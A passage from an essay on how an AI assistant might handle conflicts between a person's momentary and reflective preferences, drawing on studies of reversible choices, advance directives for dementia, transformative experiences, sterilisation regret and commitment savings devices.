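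Delay alone is enough for some conflicts. If the woman gave the order only because she was angry that evening, waiting a week may help her as much as spending the week in careful thought. But if she gave it because of a false belief about what her brother did, she could wait a year and still hold the belief. The evidence on waiting periods supports postponing conflicts caused by passing anger, but it has almost no bearing on those caused by false beliefs.

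### What it costs to keep a choice open

The archive might make her less happy with whatever she decides. Gilbert and Ebert taught Harvard students to take and print photographs, then had each give up one of two favourite prints. Some students could swap the prints during the next few days, and others had to decide for good. Over those days, the students who couldn't swap grew fonder of the print they had kept, compared with those who could. The difference remained about a week after the chance to swap had ended, but was by then only marginally significant.

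Students who knew their choice was final might have chosen more carefully, so in another experiment Gilbert and Ebert waited until people had picked a poster before telling them whether they could exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, those who couldn't exchange it had moved it up their ranking of nine posters by an average of 0.7 places, while those who could had hardly moved it. People asked to predict their feelings didn't foresee any effect. When the researchers described the two versions to 89 other students, 66% said they would rather be in the one that allowed exchanges.

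Only 25 students reported their actual feelings in the photography study and 29 in the poster study, and none had much to lose. But if the effect holds for the woman, the archive has a drawback she won't expect when she agrees to it. Hiding the archive from her would avoid this, but it would deceive her. Reminding her less often may not help much, because the students who could swap reported thinking about the prints roughly as much as the others did.

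The experiments also give a reason not to judge the plan by how she feels afterwards. If the archive empties by accident, she may soon feel better about the loss than she would have felt about an open choice. This would show that people cope well with what they can't change, not that she would have chosen deletion.

People can also give up too much to keep options open. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had 157 people play a computer game with three rooms. Every room paid an average of about 3 cents per click, and switching rooms used up one of the player's hundred clicks. In one version, ignored doors shrank and disappeared after fifteen clicks. Those players switched rooms 16.7 times on average, compared with 7.5 when the doors stayed open. They earned 14% less than they would have by staying in one room, while the other group earned 8% less.

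Some of this moving was sensible, since the players didn't know at first that the rooms paid the same on average. So Shin and Ariely told some players this in a second experiment. Those players moved less overall, but they still moved more when the doors shrank than when the doors stayed the same size. The last of the four experiments gave some evidence that people moved to avoid losing an option rather than because they enjoyed flexibility.

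The result affects how the assistant should remind the woman. A message that her photographs "will be permanently deleted in three days" might lead her to restore them only because they are about to disappear. The assistant would then learn how she reacts to losing an option rather than whether she wants to keep the photographs. It would do better to ask well before the deadline and tell her that she can have more time.

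### The parts of a workable plan

A good plan starts with the assistant writing down the postponed question, so that nobody can later adjust the wording to suit an answer. The question could be "Do you want these pictures back, kept out of sight, or destroyed?" This is better than "Do you still want the photographs gone?", which is too vague because on the first evening she wanted to stop seeing her brother's face and may not have cared whether the files existed.

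The plan should also name the information she is waiting for. The buyers whose goods arrived after the cancellation period had time to think, but they had to decide before they could try the goods. The woman might want to hear her brother's account or talk to the aunt who was in the room. If she won't see either of them until a wedding in July, a window that closes in May is too short, and the assistant should arrange a longer one now.

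The review has to come well before the window closes. She needs time to answer, and the assistant needs time to ask again if she doesn't and to fix the archive if a restoration fails. The review shouldn't fall on an emotionally charged date, such as her late mother's birthday.

Somebody has to be responsible for the decision, and in this case it is the woman. She can name a person to contact if she doesn't reply, but that person should only try to reach her, not choose for her. The assistant shouldn't decide in her absence, because it also runs the archive and controls the reminders.

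The rule for what happens if nobody answers the question may matter more than anything else in the plan. For example, licensed gun dealers in the United States have to request a background check on a buyer. But according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*, if the check is still unfinished after three business days, the sale goes ahead by default, just as it would if the buyer had passed.

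If she doesn't respond, the photographs should normally be kept, because she can still delete them later and storage costs almost nothing. She is entitled to choose deletion as the default instead, but she should confirm that choice when she is calm, since otherwise the order she gave in anger would take effect ninety days late.

Finally, the plan needs an undo that she has tried herself. A test on the first evening isn't enough for a three-month window, so the plan should include another test later.

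### An example with dates

The quarrel happens on 1 March, and the archive will keep the files until 30 May.

| Date | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The assistant archives the pictures, and the woman restores one herself as a test |
| 2 March | 1 | She reads the plan again after a night's sleep and changes anything she dislikes |
| 12 April | 42 | She restores a second picture, and the assistant checks the storage rules |
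| 26 April to 9 May | 56–69 | She talks to her aunt and spends two weeks without the assistant |
| 10 May | 70 | The assistant puts the written question to her aloud |
| 17 May | 77 | If she hasn't answered, a cousin she named asks her to reply |
| 24 May | 84 | If she still hasn't answered, the assistant extends the archive to 28 August |
| 30 May | 90 | The original window would have closed |

If she doesn't want to look at any pictures on 12 April, she can test the archive with one that doesn't show her brother. The two weeks away from the assistant serve as the check described earlier on its influence.

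On 10 May she can ask for the pictures back, leave them out of sight or have them destroyed. She can also say "not yet", but she should then give a new date and say what she is waiting for. "My brother has promised to write in June" is a good reason to extend the window. Without such a reason, she could keep answering "not yet" every three months indefinitely.

If she chooses to destroy the pictures, the assistant should delete every copy it made for her, including the backups, and tell her that it has. If it secretly kept a copy for her own good, she would never really have had the choice. If she chooses to get the pictures back, the assistant should restore them and stop raising the subject. Gilbert and Ebert's results suggest that she may be happier once the matter is closed.

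She might ignore the August review too. The assistant could then move the files to a drive she controls and stop asking. The question would still be open, but she would know where the files are and could destroy them without anyone's help.

### Who may say that reflection is finished

A person can always think longer, and her answer may depend on when she is asked, as with Kanwal and Tran's test of endorsement. So her reflection can only be finished enough for this decision. It is finished enough when she has had the chance to learn what the plan listed, the assistant has asked her when she was able to answer, and she has given an answer she is willing to act on.

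The assistant shouldn't decide when she has reached that point. Suppose she is torn, and on any given Sunday there is a 30% chance that she would ask for the pictures back and a 70% chance that she would have them destroyed. An assistant that asks every Sunday and stops as soon as she wants them back will get that answer within twelve weeks with probability

1 − 0.7¹² ≈ 0.99

An assistant that stops asking as soon as she says "destroy them" will get that answer within three weeks with probability 1 − 0.3³, or about 0.97. Her real answers wouldn't be independent from week to week, so these figures exaggerate the effect. But an assistant that can choose when to stop asking can still largely choose her answer without telling her anything false. Fixing the review date in March prevents this.

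A fixed date may catch her in a bad week, so she, but not the assistant, should be able to move it. She should also be able to decide early. If she says in April that she has talked to her aunt and wants the pictures destroyed, there is little point in making her wait until May.

The woman might say, ten minutes after the quarrel, that she has reflected and made up her mind. This case is awkward because someone who has thought for years about cutting off her brother could truthfully say the same thing. The assistant can ask what she has considered, and her answer will often show whether she has really thought it through. If it doesn't, the assistant can ask her to confirm in the morning. She would have to wait one night, but the pictures are already out of sight.

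She can also refuse to reflect at all. Some people don't want to spend a spring thinking about a quarrel, and the proposal doesn't give the assistant authority to make them. The assistant only has to keep her able to reconsider.

### Whether an AI could do the reflecting for her

All of this takes weeks, and a controller might predict her answer on the first evening. If the prediction is right, the aunt, the cousin and the two tests of the archive may seem unnecessary, since they only confirm it.

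Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition depends on predictions of this kind. In a case like Fred's they are easy, so it would be silly to make him spend a month on the question.

The opposing view is that reflection partly creates the preference. What the woman wants in May could depend on whom she talks to, what her aunt remembers and whether her brother writes first. Before any of this happens, she may be able to reach several different answers through reasonable reflection, and a controller that predicts one of them has also chosen a way of reflecting for her. On this view, the choice of how to reflect is hers as much as the conclusion is. She might ask her aunt and not her cousin, or think about it alone on a walk.

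Defenders of prediction can reply that the controller could also predict the route, by modeling her decision to ask her aunt and then the conversation itself. But a model detailed enough to follow her through months of changing her mind might come close to living those months in her place, which would raise moral questions about the model itself. It would also have to stay accurate as her views changed. Gillen, in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, thinks that a true simulation of a person would share that person's goals, but that staying faithful through learning and reflection is a demanding standard that developers of current language models aren't trying to meet.

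Nobody has shown that such prediction is impossible, but the argument for living through reflection holds even if it is possible. Prediction works best when it saves the least time. If she lacks a fact, the controller can tell her and hear her answer within a minute. If she is angry, it can probably predict what she will say when she is calm, but waiting a few days will show whether it was right. If she has no settled preference, avoiding months of reflection might be worthwhile, but the controller has no fixed answer to predict.

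A confident prediction is still useful. If the controller predicts that she will almost certainly want the pictures back, it can make two backups instead of one and arrange a longer window. If it predicts that she will learn something important from her aunt, it can suggest that she call. It shouldn't volunteer the prediction before she answers, because people may drift towards what an expert expects of them.

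On 1 March, the controller could instead record its prediction where she can read it after the review. With permission from many users, the designer could then compare the controller's predictions with their answers. If the controller gives a 95% chance of restoration in 200 cases and only 150 people restore their files, it is overconfident, and designers should trust it less when it sets the length of a window. Even an excellent record wouldn't entitle it to answer for her, because a controller that is right about 95 people in 100 still has to ask to find out which five it is wrong about. If it predicted that she would want the pictures back but she tells it on 10 May to destroy them, it should destroy them.

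## Handling choices that cannot be undone or cannot wait

The woman's photographs could stay in an archive while she decided. Some decisions have no similar reversible option, and an AI that tries to postpone them may end up making them by accident.

### Why postponement fails

In some cases every option is irreversible. Suppose a man's sister needs a kidney within weeks and he is the only match. If he gives her one, he can't get it back, and if he refuses, she will die. An assistant can only help him compare these two permanent losses.

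In others, the time to act will certainly run out before the person can finish reflecting, whereas in the house sale it only might. A man arrives at a hospital with a severe infection. He is feverish, pulls out his drip and tells the staff to leave him alone. His head would probably clear within two days, but without antibiotics he will probably die tonight.

What a person wants can also be irreversible in itself. A 28-year-old woman asks for sterilisation because she never wants to think about pregnancy again. A long-lasting contraceptive would be a reversible substitute, but it would leave open the question of pregnancy, which she wants to settle for good.

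Someone deciding whether to have a first child may have years to think and still be unable to learn what she most needs to know, which is what being a parent would be like for her. According to one influential account, she can learn this only by becoming a parent.

Finally, the person may have lost the ability to reflect. A woman signs a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she gets dementia. She then gets dementia and seems to enjoy her life. Prolonging her life keeps the choice open, but she will never be able to reflect on it.

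One case can fail for several reasons. A decision about children, for example, has a closing window too. Knowing which reason applies still helps, because the remedies differ. Restoring judgement quickly would solve the problem for the man with the infection, but nobody can do that for the woman with dementia.

### Treating someone who refuses in an emergency

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, there is a rough consensus in medical ethics that doctors must ultimately defer to a patient who has enough mental capacity to make the decision. If a patient has that capacity now and refuses treatment, a confident prediction that he will change his mind is therefore not enough to justify treating him.

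Pope (2023), in a lecture on the law of advance directives, stresses that incapacity must be proved and can vary with the decision and the time. A patient may be unable to make a complex decision but still able to choose her dinner or appoint someone to decide for her. She may have capacity in the morning but not in the afternoon. If the loss is reversible, doctors should restore her capacity where they can, because it is better to hear from the patient herself.

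For the man with the infection, the only way to restore capacity is to give him the treatment he is refusing. In many countries, doctors may give urgent treatment without consent if the patient lacks capacity and has not validly refused it in advance. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires whoever decides for him to consider whether he is likely to regain capacity, and when. It also forbids treating him as lacking capacity merely because his decision is unwise. If he needs antibiotics tonight and an operation next week, the doctors should give the antibiotics and ask him about the operation once he regains capacity.

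This looks like the archive case again, because only a man who survives can later refuse further treatment. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, offers a philosophical basis for keeping such choices open. She treats a person's present and future selves as agents with equal claims to live by their own principles. The present self is therefore obliged to preserve what the future self would need to pursue any set of principles, such as health, education and basic freedoms. In her example, a young athlete may specialise early but should also get an education that would be useful in a different life.

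The obligation is not absolute. Viganò argues that it counts against suicide, but that ending the pain of a terminal illness or constant suffering may outweigh it. More importantly for an AI, a person has this obligation to their own future self, and it does not follow that a hospital or a controller may enforce it. Viganò adapts the idea from Joel Feinberg's work on a child's right to an open future, and she notes that Feinberg thought an adult's present autonomy takes precedence over their probable future good.

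Treating the man to preserve his later choice overrides his choice tonight, so it isn't neutral. He wanted the staff to leave him alone, and they may have to hold him down. For some patients, the treatment itself is the harm they want to avoid. If doctors give blood to a Jehovah's Witness who refuses it on religious grounds, asking her again in the morning can't undo the transfusion.

His gratitude afterwards would not show that treatment was neutral either. He may thank the doctors if they treat him, but if they don't, he will be dead and unable to complain or to say that he meant it. A person may also approve of an intervention only because it changed their values, as the converted Bob does. The philosopher Pettigrew raises this problem about nudges, which are small interventions meant to steer people's choices. Antibiotics are unlikely to change this man's values, so his thanks would still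 be some evidence in favour of treating him.

An AI that advises the hospital should therefore keep its prediction of what the patient will want later separate from any assessment of his capacity to decide. It should never treat his refusal as proof of incapacity, because then a patient could show he was fit to decide only by agreeing with the AI.

### An earlier directive and a contented patient

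In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student described as one of the happiest people he had ever met. Dworkin imagines that she had signed a directive while she was well. Bae (2018) recounts in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* that the directive refuses everything beyond palliative care, because Margo thought a life with dementia lacks things she considered essential, including self-awareness. Suppose she now gets pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

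In the usual legal approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the person deciding for a patient should first follow a directive if there is one. Without one, they should reconstruct what the patient would have decided, which lawyers call substituted judgment. Only if they can't do that should they ask what would be best for the patient. Directives and substituted judgment were first used for patients who had lost consciousness and so, unlike Margo, had no new interests that could conflict with their old ones.

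Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which are interests in having what one cares about come true. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Similarly, Margo's interest in avoiding a life she found degrading can still matter when she no longer understands it. Dworkin holds that she formed this interest while autonomous and can't replace it now because she can no longer act from genuine conviction.

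Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objected in 1986 to giving past interests such authority. She argued that a treatment decision can affect only the patient's present and future, so nobody can now improve things for the woman who signed. The example of the sailor's boat partly answers this objection, since people do honour the wishes of the dead. But preserving a boat harms nobody, while withholding the antibiotics would probably kill a woman who is enjoying her life.

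Dresser also raised the possibility that such a large psychological change leaves a different individual, over whom the signer has no authority. Buchanan and Brock reply that the signer's authority depends on whether the later individual is still a person. If she is not, they think the signer has something like a property right to decide what happens to her. The Stanford entry notes that extending such a right to a conscious being is controversial and needs further defence.

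Dresser's more recent reasons for limiting dementia directives are practical. In slides titled *Advance Care Planning*, she lists obstacles to an informed choice, how poorly people predict the quality of life with dementia, and possible harm to people living with it. Margo's directive was a careful prediction about a life she had never experienced.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska, who wrote the Stanford entry, thinks that Dworkin combines two abilities that dementia can separate, the ability to value things and the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may still care about her family but be too confused to arrange a visit. By Dworkin's standard she is no longer autonomous, so her earlier wishes prevail. Jaworska argues that caring about her family is enough to give her present interests authority, and that other people should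 help her act on what she values.

People close to Margo can therefore help settle part of the dispute by finding out whether she still values anything or only has pleasant and unpleasant moments. The answer would not settle everything, because philosophers also disagree about patients who no longer value anything. Jeff McMahan thinks the earlier self's interests should prevail because they belong to the longer and more substantial part of the life. Jaworska replies that survival matters more to the present patient than a well-rounded life story did to the earlier one, because a period of senility at the end can do only so much damage to a successful life.

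An AI can't escape the question by treating Margo now and returning to it later. Waiting would help only if a later Margo were better placed to choose, and none will be. Meanwhile, each month of treatment gives her another month of the life she wanted to avoid. (A directive meant to bind someone through a passing episode is a different matter, because that person expects to recover.)

American law also limits what a directive can ask for. Steinbock and Menzel, in *Advance directives for refusing life-sustaining treatment in dementia*, explain that aid-in-dying laws require patients to have a prognosis of six months or less and to be competent when they take the drug. An advance request for the drug would therefore be invalid.

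### Choices that change the chooser

Dementia takes away the ability to reflect. A person deciding whether to have a first child can reflect but, according to the philosopher L. A. Paul, can't get the knowledge they seem to need to make the decision.

Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that a person who has never had a child can't give a value to what having one would be like. This is an objection to the way people are supposed to decide, which is to imagine life with and without a child, judge how good each would be for them, and choose the better one. The house sale involved the same kind of calculation.

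Paul compares the prospective parent to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has studied everything about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until Mary leaves the room, she can't know what seeing red is like, or whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if a person has to undergo it to know what it is like. If it also changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences, it is "personally transformative". Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually only epistemically transformative, but for most people having a first child is both. Paul thinks babysitting and talking to other parents don't help enough, because neither is close enough to having a child of one's own.

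Some decision rules are designed for people who lack information. Maximin, for instance, needs no probabilities and picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. But it still requires the person to rank the outcomes, which Paul says they can't do. Even if they could, the rule would give strange advice. Crooked Timber's *What you can't expect when you're expecting* (2013) gives the example of Suzy, who believes she would love to have a baby. If the worst outcome of having a child is worse than the worst outcome of not having one, the rule requires Suzy and everyone else who follows it to stay childless, whatever they feel.

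Another approach is to ignore one's own expectations and go by how other people's lives turned out. Paul describes the evidence available to her as mixed, though many studies found lower life satisfaction among parents with children at home. Someone who followed those averages would stay childless even if she had always wanted a child. If the averages were higher for parents, she would have a child even if she was sure it would make her miserable. Paul concludes that a prospective parent can either choose rationally by disregarding her own feelings or follow her feelings and not choose rationally. Paul finds neither option attractive.

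Paul argues only that people can't rationally choose whether to have a child on the basis of what they think parenthood will be like. She leaves room for other grounds, including moral ones. Several writers reject even this limited claim. *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) maintains that people can decide rationally whether to try for a child, and *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting* argues that they can form reasonable expectations about parenthood.

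The comparison with Mary does seem too strong. A prospective parent knows that she will sleep less and spend more, and how she has coped with exhaustion and dependence before. An assistant can add to this by working out the cost of childcare or finding parents in similar circumstances. But it can't tell her how she would feel about her own child, and Paul points out that this feeling could outweigh everything she knows.

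Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a related problem three decades earlier in *Opting*. She uses "opting" to mean making a choice that the person knows is irrevocable and likely to transform their beliefs and values, and after which they continue to measure their life against the alternative they rejected. She argues that such a choice replaces the basis on which a person judges what is rational. Before the choice, people can use only their current beliefs and values, and they can't tell which ones they will have later.

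A note in Ullmann-Margalit's essay *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents. He eventually had a child, became boring in the same way, and was happy. He approved of his new preferences once he had them, although he had not wanted to acquire them. He may have been calm and well informed both before and after, so an AI trying to follow his reflective preference would have two to choose from. Ullmann-Margalit asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" but doesn't say which preference should count.

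Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, thinks this account gives reason too small a part in changes of values. People can test even their deepest values by seeing where they lead, as many did when they became disillusioned with communism or with life on a kibbutz. This is persuasive about how values change in general, but the test requires living with the results, and a parent who gets a bad result can't leave parenthood as one might leave a kibbutz.

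Ullmann-Margalit also suggests breaking a big decision into smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. Neuroscience News reports on research that calls this strategy "testing the waters". It is another form of the proposal to postpone conflicts, and it works when a trial is enough like the real thing, but some decisions, such as having a child, can't be tried out temporarily.

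Small steps also carry a risk, which Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. People who drift know they are making decisions but don't notice that any of them is big, and only later see that together these decisions have settled the course of their lives. An assistant that divides a large choice into stages should therefore tell the person which stage is the last they can reverse. It should also point out that delay can settle the matter, because someone who follows its advice to think for another year, year after year, may become too old to have a child.

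### Regret after sterilisation

If a person can't tell by reflecting beforehand how a choice will turn out, an AI might look at what other people said after making the same choice. For example, researchers have followed women after sterilisation for decades. Some women later have surgery to reverse it or try in vitro fertilisation, but neither is sure to lead to a child, so a woman should treat the choice as permanent.

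The best-known evidence comes from the US Collaborative Review of Sterilization. *Poststerilization regret* (1999) reports on 11,232 women in this study who were sterilized between 1978 and 1987, at ages 18 to 44, and followed for up to 14 years. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* gives the main result by age. The earlier follow-up figures come from *Regret after decision to have a tubal sterilization* (1985), which covers 5,022 women from the same study, and from the Guttmacher Institute, which describes an analysis of 3,672 women.

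| Time since the operation | Women | Share who expressed regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | All ages | 2.0% |
| 2 years | All ages | 2.7% |
| Within 5 years | All ages | 7% |
| Within 14 years | Over 30 at the operation | 5.9% |
| Within 14 years | 30 or younger at the operation | 20.3% |

The rows cover different groups of women, so they don't form a single curve. Still, they suggest that an AI that checked for regret after one year would miss most of it. Other studies also find more regret among younger women, though the size of the difference varies. *Regret following female sterilization at a young age* (2006), a review of 19 articles, found that women who had the operation at 30 or younger were about twice as likely as older women to express regret, and between 3.5 and 18 times as likely to ask for information about reversal.

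An AI can use these figures to make a starting estimate that other people can check, as in the house sale, and to decide how long to follow up before claiming that its advice has worked out well. It can also use them to choose what to ask. For example, the Guttmacher Institute reports more regret among women whose relationships involved substantial conflict before the operation, so an assistant could ask a woman in that position whether she would make the same choice if she and her partner separated.

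Regret rates can't show which women will regret sterilisation. Suppose the woman of 28 who wants it has no children and wants none. Going by her age, her chance of regret within 14 years is about one in five. *Robot-Assisted Tubal Reanastomosis after Sterilization* reports that regret is more common among women who had few children at the time, which would seem to raise her risk. But Healio (2024) describes an exploratory survey of people without biological children who had chosen permanent contraception, and all of them were satisfied. That survey can't show how they will feel in 14 years. She belongs to both groups, and the data don't show which one the AI should use to estimate her risk.

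Regret also means different things in different studies. In the analysis described by the Guttmacher Institute, women said whether the operation had been a good choice. Danvers and Evans, in *Risk of Sterilization Regret and Age*, counted women who had reversed the operation or definitely wanted to. A woman who wants a baby with a new husband would count as regretful under the second definition, even if she still thinks she chose well at the time. Like the man who became boring, she has an earlier and a later judgement, and the later one doesn't have authority over the earlier one just because it came later.

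The largest gap is that the cohort contains only women who had the operation, so it can't show how many women regret being refused it. Suppose an AI controlled access and turned away 1,000 women aged 30 or younger. If they resembled the women in the cohort, the AI would prevent about 203 cases of regret but also override 797 women who would not have expressed any. Some of those women would then have pregnancies they never wanted. A regret rate can't determine whether preventing that regret justifies the refusals, and Danvers and Evans conclude that age alone should not be a barrier.

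The assistant can tell the woman about these figures, explain why they may not fit her, and describe the reversible alternatives. If she has the capacity to decide, has heard all this and still wants the operation, the statistics aren't a reason for the assistant to obstruct her.

### Four rules for one patient

When postponement fails, an AI needs a fallback rule. It could follow the person's present request if they are competent to make it, follow what the evidence best suggests they would want on reflection, follow a directive they gave earlier, or choose the action that would be least bad if it turned out to be a mistake. We can compare these four rules by adding some details to Margo's case.

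Suppose Margo is diagnosed with pneumonia. The next morning she can explain that the medicine would help her breathe, and she says she wants to get better. By the afternoon she no longer remembers being ill. Her advance directive refuses antibiotics, but her sister recalls that Margo most dreaded spending years frightened and miserable, which has not happened.

| Rule | Result for Margo | What someone has to settle first |
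|---|---|---|
| Competent present request | Antibiotics, if she had capacity that morning; otherwise no answer | Whether she could make this particular decision |
| Reflective preference | Antibiotics if misery was her main fear; probably none if it was losing self-awareness | Which reasons, and which Margo, to extrapolate from |
| Earlier directive | No antibiotics | Whether the directive still has authority over her |
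| Least bad mistake | Antibiotics, if letting her die wrongly is worse than treating her wrongly | How bad each mistake would be |

Under the first rule, Margo's request should prevail over the directive if she understands this treatment and what will happen without it, as the choice of any other capable patient would. She doesn't need to be able to manage her money or remember the conversation at dinner. The rule's weakness is that it gives no guidance about a patient who lacks capacity. Whoever assesses her can also influence the result by choosing when to visit, so the AI should not choose the time.

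The second rule depends most on interpretation. The sister's evidence suggests that Margo would not have refused treatment if she had known how content she would be. But in the directive Margo gave the loss of self-awareness as a reason for refusing, and her contentment does not restore it. An AI could carefully extrapolate from her views to either accepting or refusing treatment, and Margo could not correct it.

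The directive is easier to apply, people can rely on it when they plan their lives, and anyone can check whether the AI followed it. But following it holds Margo to a prediction she made without experience, and gives no weight to anything she has come to care about since.

The last rule seems to avoid the philosophical dispute, but a small calculation shows that it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the directive ought to prevail. Suppose that wrongly letting Margo die would cost 10 and wrongly keeping her alive would cost 4. Withholding the antibiotics then has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), and giving them has an expected cost of 4p. Treatment is better if

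10(1 − p) > 4p

which holds whenever p is below about 0.71. If the rule considers only the worst possible mistake, as maximin does, p drops out and the AI treats her even when it is 99% sure that the directive should prevail. It will do the same with the next infection and the one after that, so her directive will never have any effect.

Dworkin would also reject the numbers assigned to the two harms. If years of dementia would spoil the life Margo had made for herself, the harm of wrongly keeping her alive might be 12 instead of 4, and treatment would be better only if p were below about 0.45. Choosing these numbers means taking a side between Dworkin and his critics, and an AI that chose them would do so without appearing to.

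The first rule should take priority wherever it applies, because it is the only one of the four that still lets the patient correct the AI herself. When it doesn't settle the choice, the other three conflict for reasons that better prediction won't remove. A designer should therefore decide in advance who will choose between them. This could be someone Margo appointed while she was well, or a court if her family disagree.

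The AI can't stay neutral by declining to act. If it does nothing for Margo because the question is too hard, she will probably die, which is what following the directive would have led to. If it leaves the man with the infection alone, it permanently follows his present preference. If it won't arrange the sterilisation, the 28-year-old woman stays fertile against her wishes, just as she would if the AI had decided that her future self should prevail. In each case, someone must have the authority to decide which preference counts. The AI should reach that person while there is still time to act, and tell them what will happen if they don't answer.

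## Handling requests to give up an option

On Monday, a man who has been losing money on betting sites asks his assistant to lock him out of all of them for six months and to make sure he can't undo it. On Friday, he tells the assistant to let him back in. An assistant that always served what he wanted at the moment and kept every option open would lift the block whenever he asked, and so would consistently favour his Friday preference over his Monday one.

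A reversible block that he can lift in two clicks doesn't give him the commitment he asked for. On reflection, he prefers to have fewer options, so an AI that tried only to maximise his options would count his request as a loss.

### How removing an option can help

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) mentions people who become willing to lose far more money as soon as they sit down at a poker table. Suppose one of these people would most like to bet for an hour and stop, would next prefer not to bet at all, and would least like to bet all night. They rank the options this way before they start and again the next day, but while betting they would rather go on all night.

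If he foresees that he won't stop after an hour, he should stay away. But if he can first install a limit that ends the session after an hour, then for the trouble of installing it he gets the evening he wanted, which he could not have had if he had kept the option to continue.

### Two ways to value a menu

Economists study such choices by asking how people value menus. A person picks a menu now and will pick one item from it later.

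In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) assumes that a menu is always at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. He shows that people who choose menus in this way can be described as uncertain about their future tastes. For example, suppose a woman is choosing a restaurant in the morning and will be in one of three equally likely moods at lunch. She would score the dishes as follows:

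| Mood at lunch | Vegetarian dish | Hamburger | Dessert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants something light | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Wants something filling | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Wants something sweet | 3 | 0 | 6 |

A menu's value is the average, across her moods, of the best score she can get from it. The vegetarian dish alone is worth 4. Adding the hamburger raises this to 5, and adding the dessert raises it to 6. A new item can never lower the value, because she can ignore it.

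Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, drop the assumption that ignoring an item costs nothing. In their model, a menu A is worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any item on the menu. Here u is how good an item is for her if it is the only one available, and v is how tempting it is. At lunch she picks the item with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference between the temptation of the most tempting item and that of the item she picks.

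Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 10 and v = 0, the hamburger has u = 4 and v = 4, and the dessert has u = 3 and v = 9. The vegetarian dish alone is worth 10. If the hamburger is also on the menu, she still picks the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 4, to 6. If the dessert is there too, she eats it because its u + v is 12, compared with 10 for the vegetarian dish, and the menu is worth only 3.

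| Menu | If she is unsure of her tastes | If she is tempted |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish | 4 | 10 |
| Vegetarian dish and hamburger | 5 | 6 |
| Vegetarian dish, hamburger and dessert | 6 | 3 |

The hamburger makes the second menu worse even though she doesn't eat it. An assistant that looked only at what she ate would miss this. It could learn more from her choice of restaurant, since someone who deliberately picks one without hamburgers is probably avoiding a temptation.

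The same person can want commitment in some circumstances and flexibility in others. For example, a saver may want no access to her money while she is shopping but full access if her child falls ill. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's approach to allow for both preferences.

Gul and Pesendorfer also assume that only the most tempting item on a menu matters. They acknowledge that temptations might instead add up, so that two good menus combine into one that is worse than either. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue that the assumption rules out plausible kinds of temptation. The man might resist one betting site but not ten, so the assistant should ask him about the whole set.

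### One person or two

In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the woman's preferences don't change between morning and lunch, so removing the dessert that tempts her clearly makes her better off. An older approach, which Strotz began in 1955, treats her as having different preferences at different times. Under that approach, removing an option can't clearly make her better off, because it goes against what she wants at one of those times.

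Gul and Pesendorfer point out that if a person always gives in, the two approaches predict the same behaviour. The assistant therefore can't tell from more data about the man's Fridays whether it would be protecting him from a temptation or taking sides between two versions of him. His own view of them is better evidence, especially if he has held it for a long time.

### What happened when people could bind themselves

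*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested a commitment savings account at a bank in the Philippines. Customers chose a date or a target amount and couldn't withdraw their money before reaching it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only special feature. Of the 710 customers who received the offer, 202 (28%) accepted. In *Price and Control Elasticities of Demand for Savings* (Karlan and Zinman, 2014), 23% accepted a commitment account in a trial with 10,000 door-to-door offers.

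After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in a control group. This was only 411 pesos per person, or about $8, and the estimate was imprecise. A third group received the same encouragement to save but no special account. The average difference between this group and customers offered the account was not statistically significant, although those offered the account were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

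Half of those who opened an account never deposited more than the minimum. But 110 accounts reached their chosen date within the year, and the owners of 109 left the money in. Inertia may explain some of this, but few of these owners seem to have been impatient for the restriction to end.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers at the same bank a harsher contract. Smokers deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Only 11% of those offered the contract signed it, and they deposited an average of about $11, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

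Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months. The effect persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, when no money depended on the result. But 66% of those who signed failed to quit. Giné and colleagues note that these people had made smaller deposits, which limited their losses, and that several reported spending less on cigarettes. (Karlan was president of a company that sold commitment contracts, and Zinman advised it.)

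The average effect of a commitment can look good even when most participants lose money. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) let people on low incomes choose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Savings at the bank rose substantially on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. They may have chosen penalties too small to overcome their problems with self-control.

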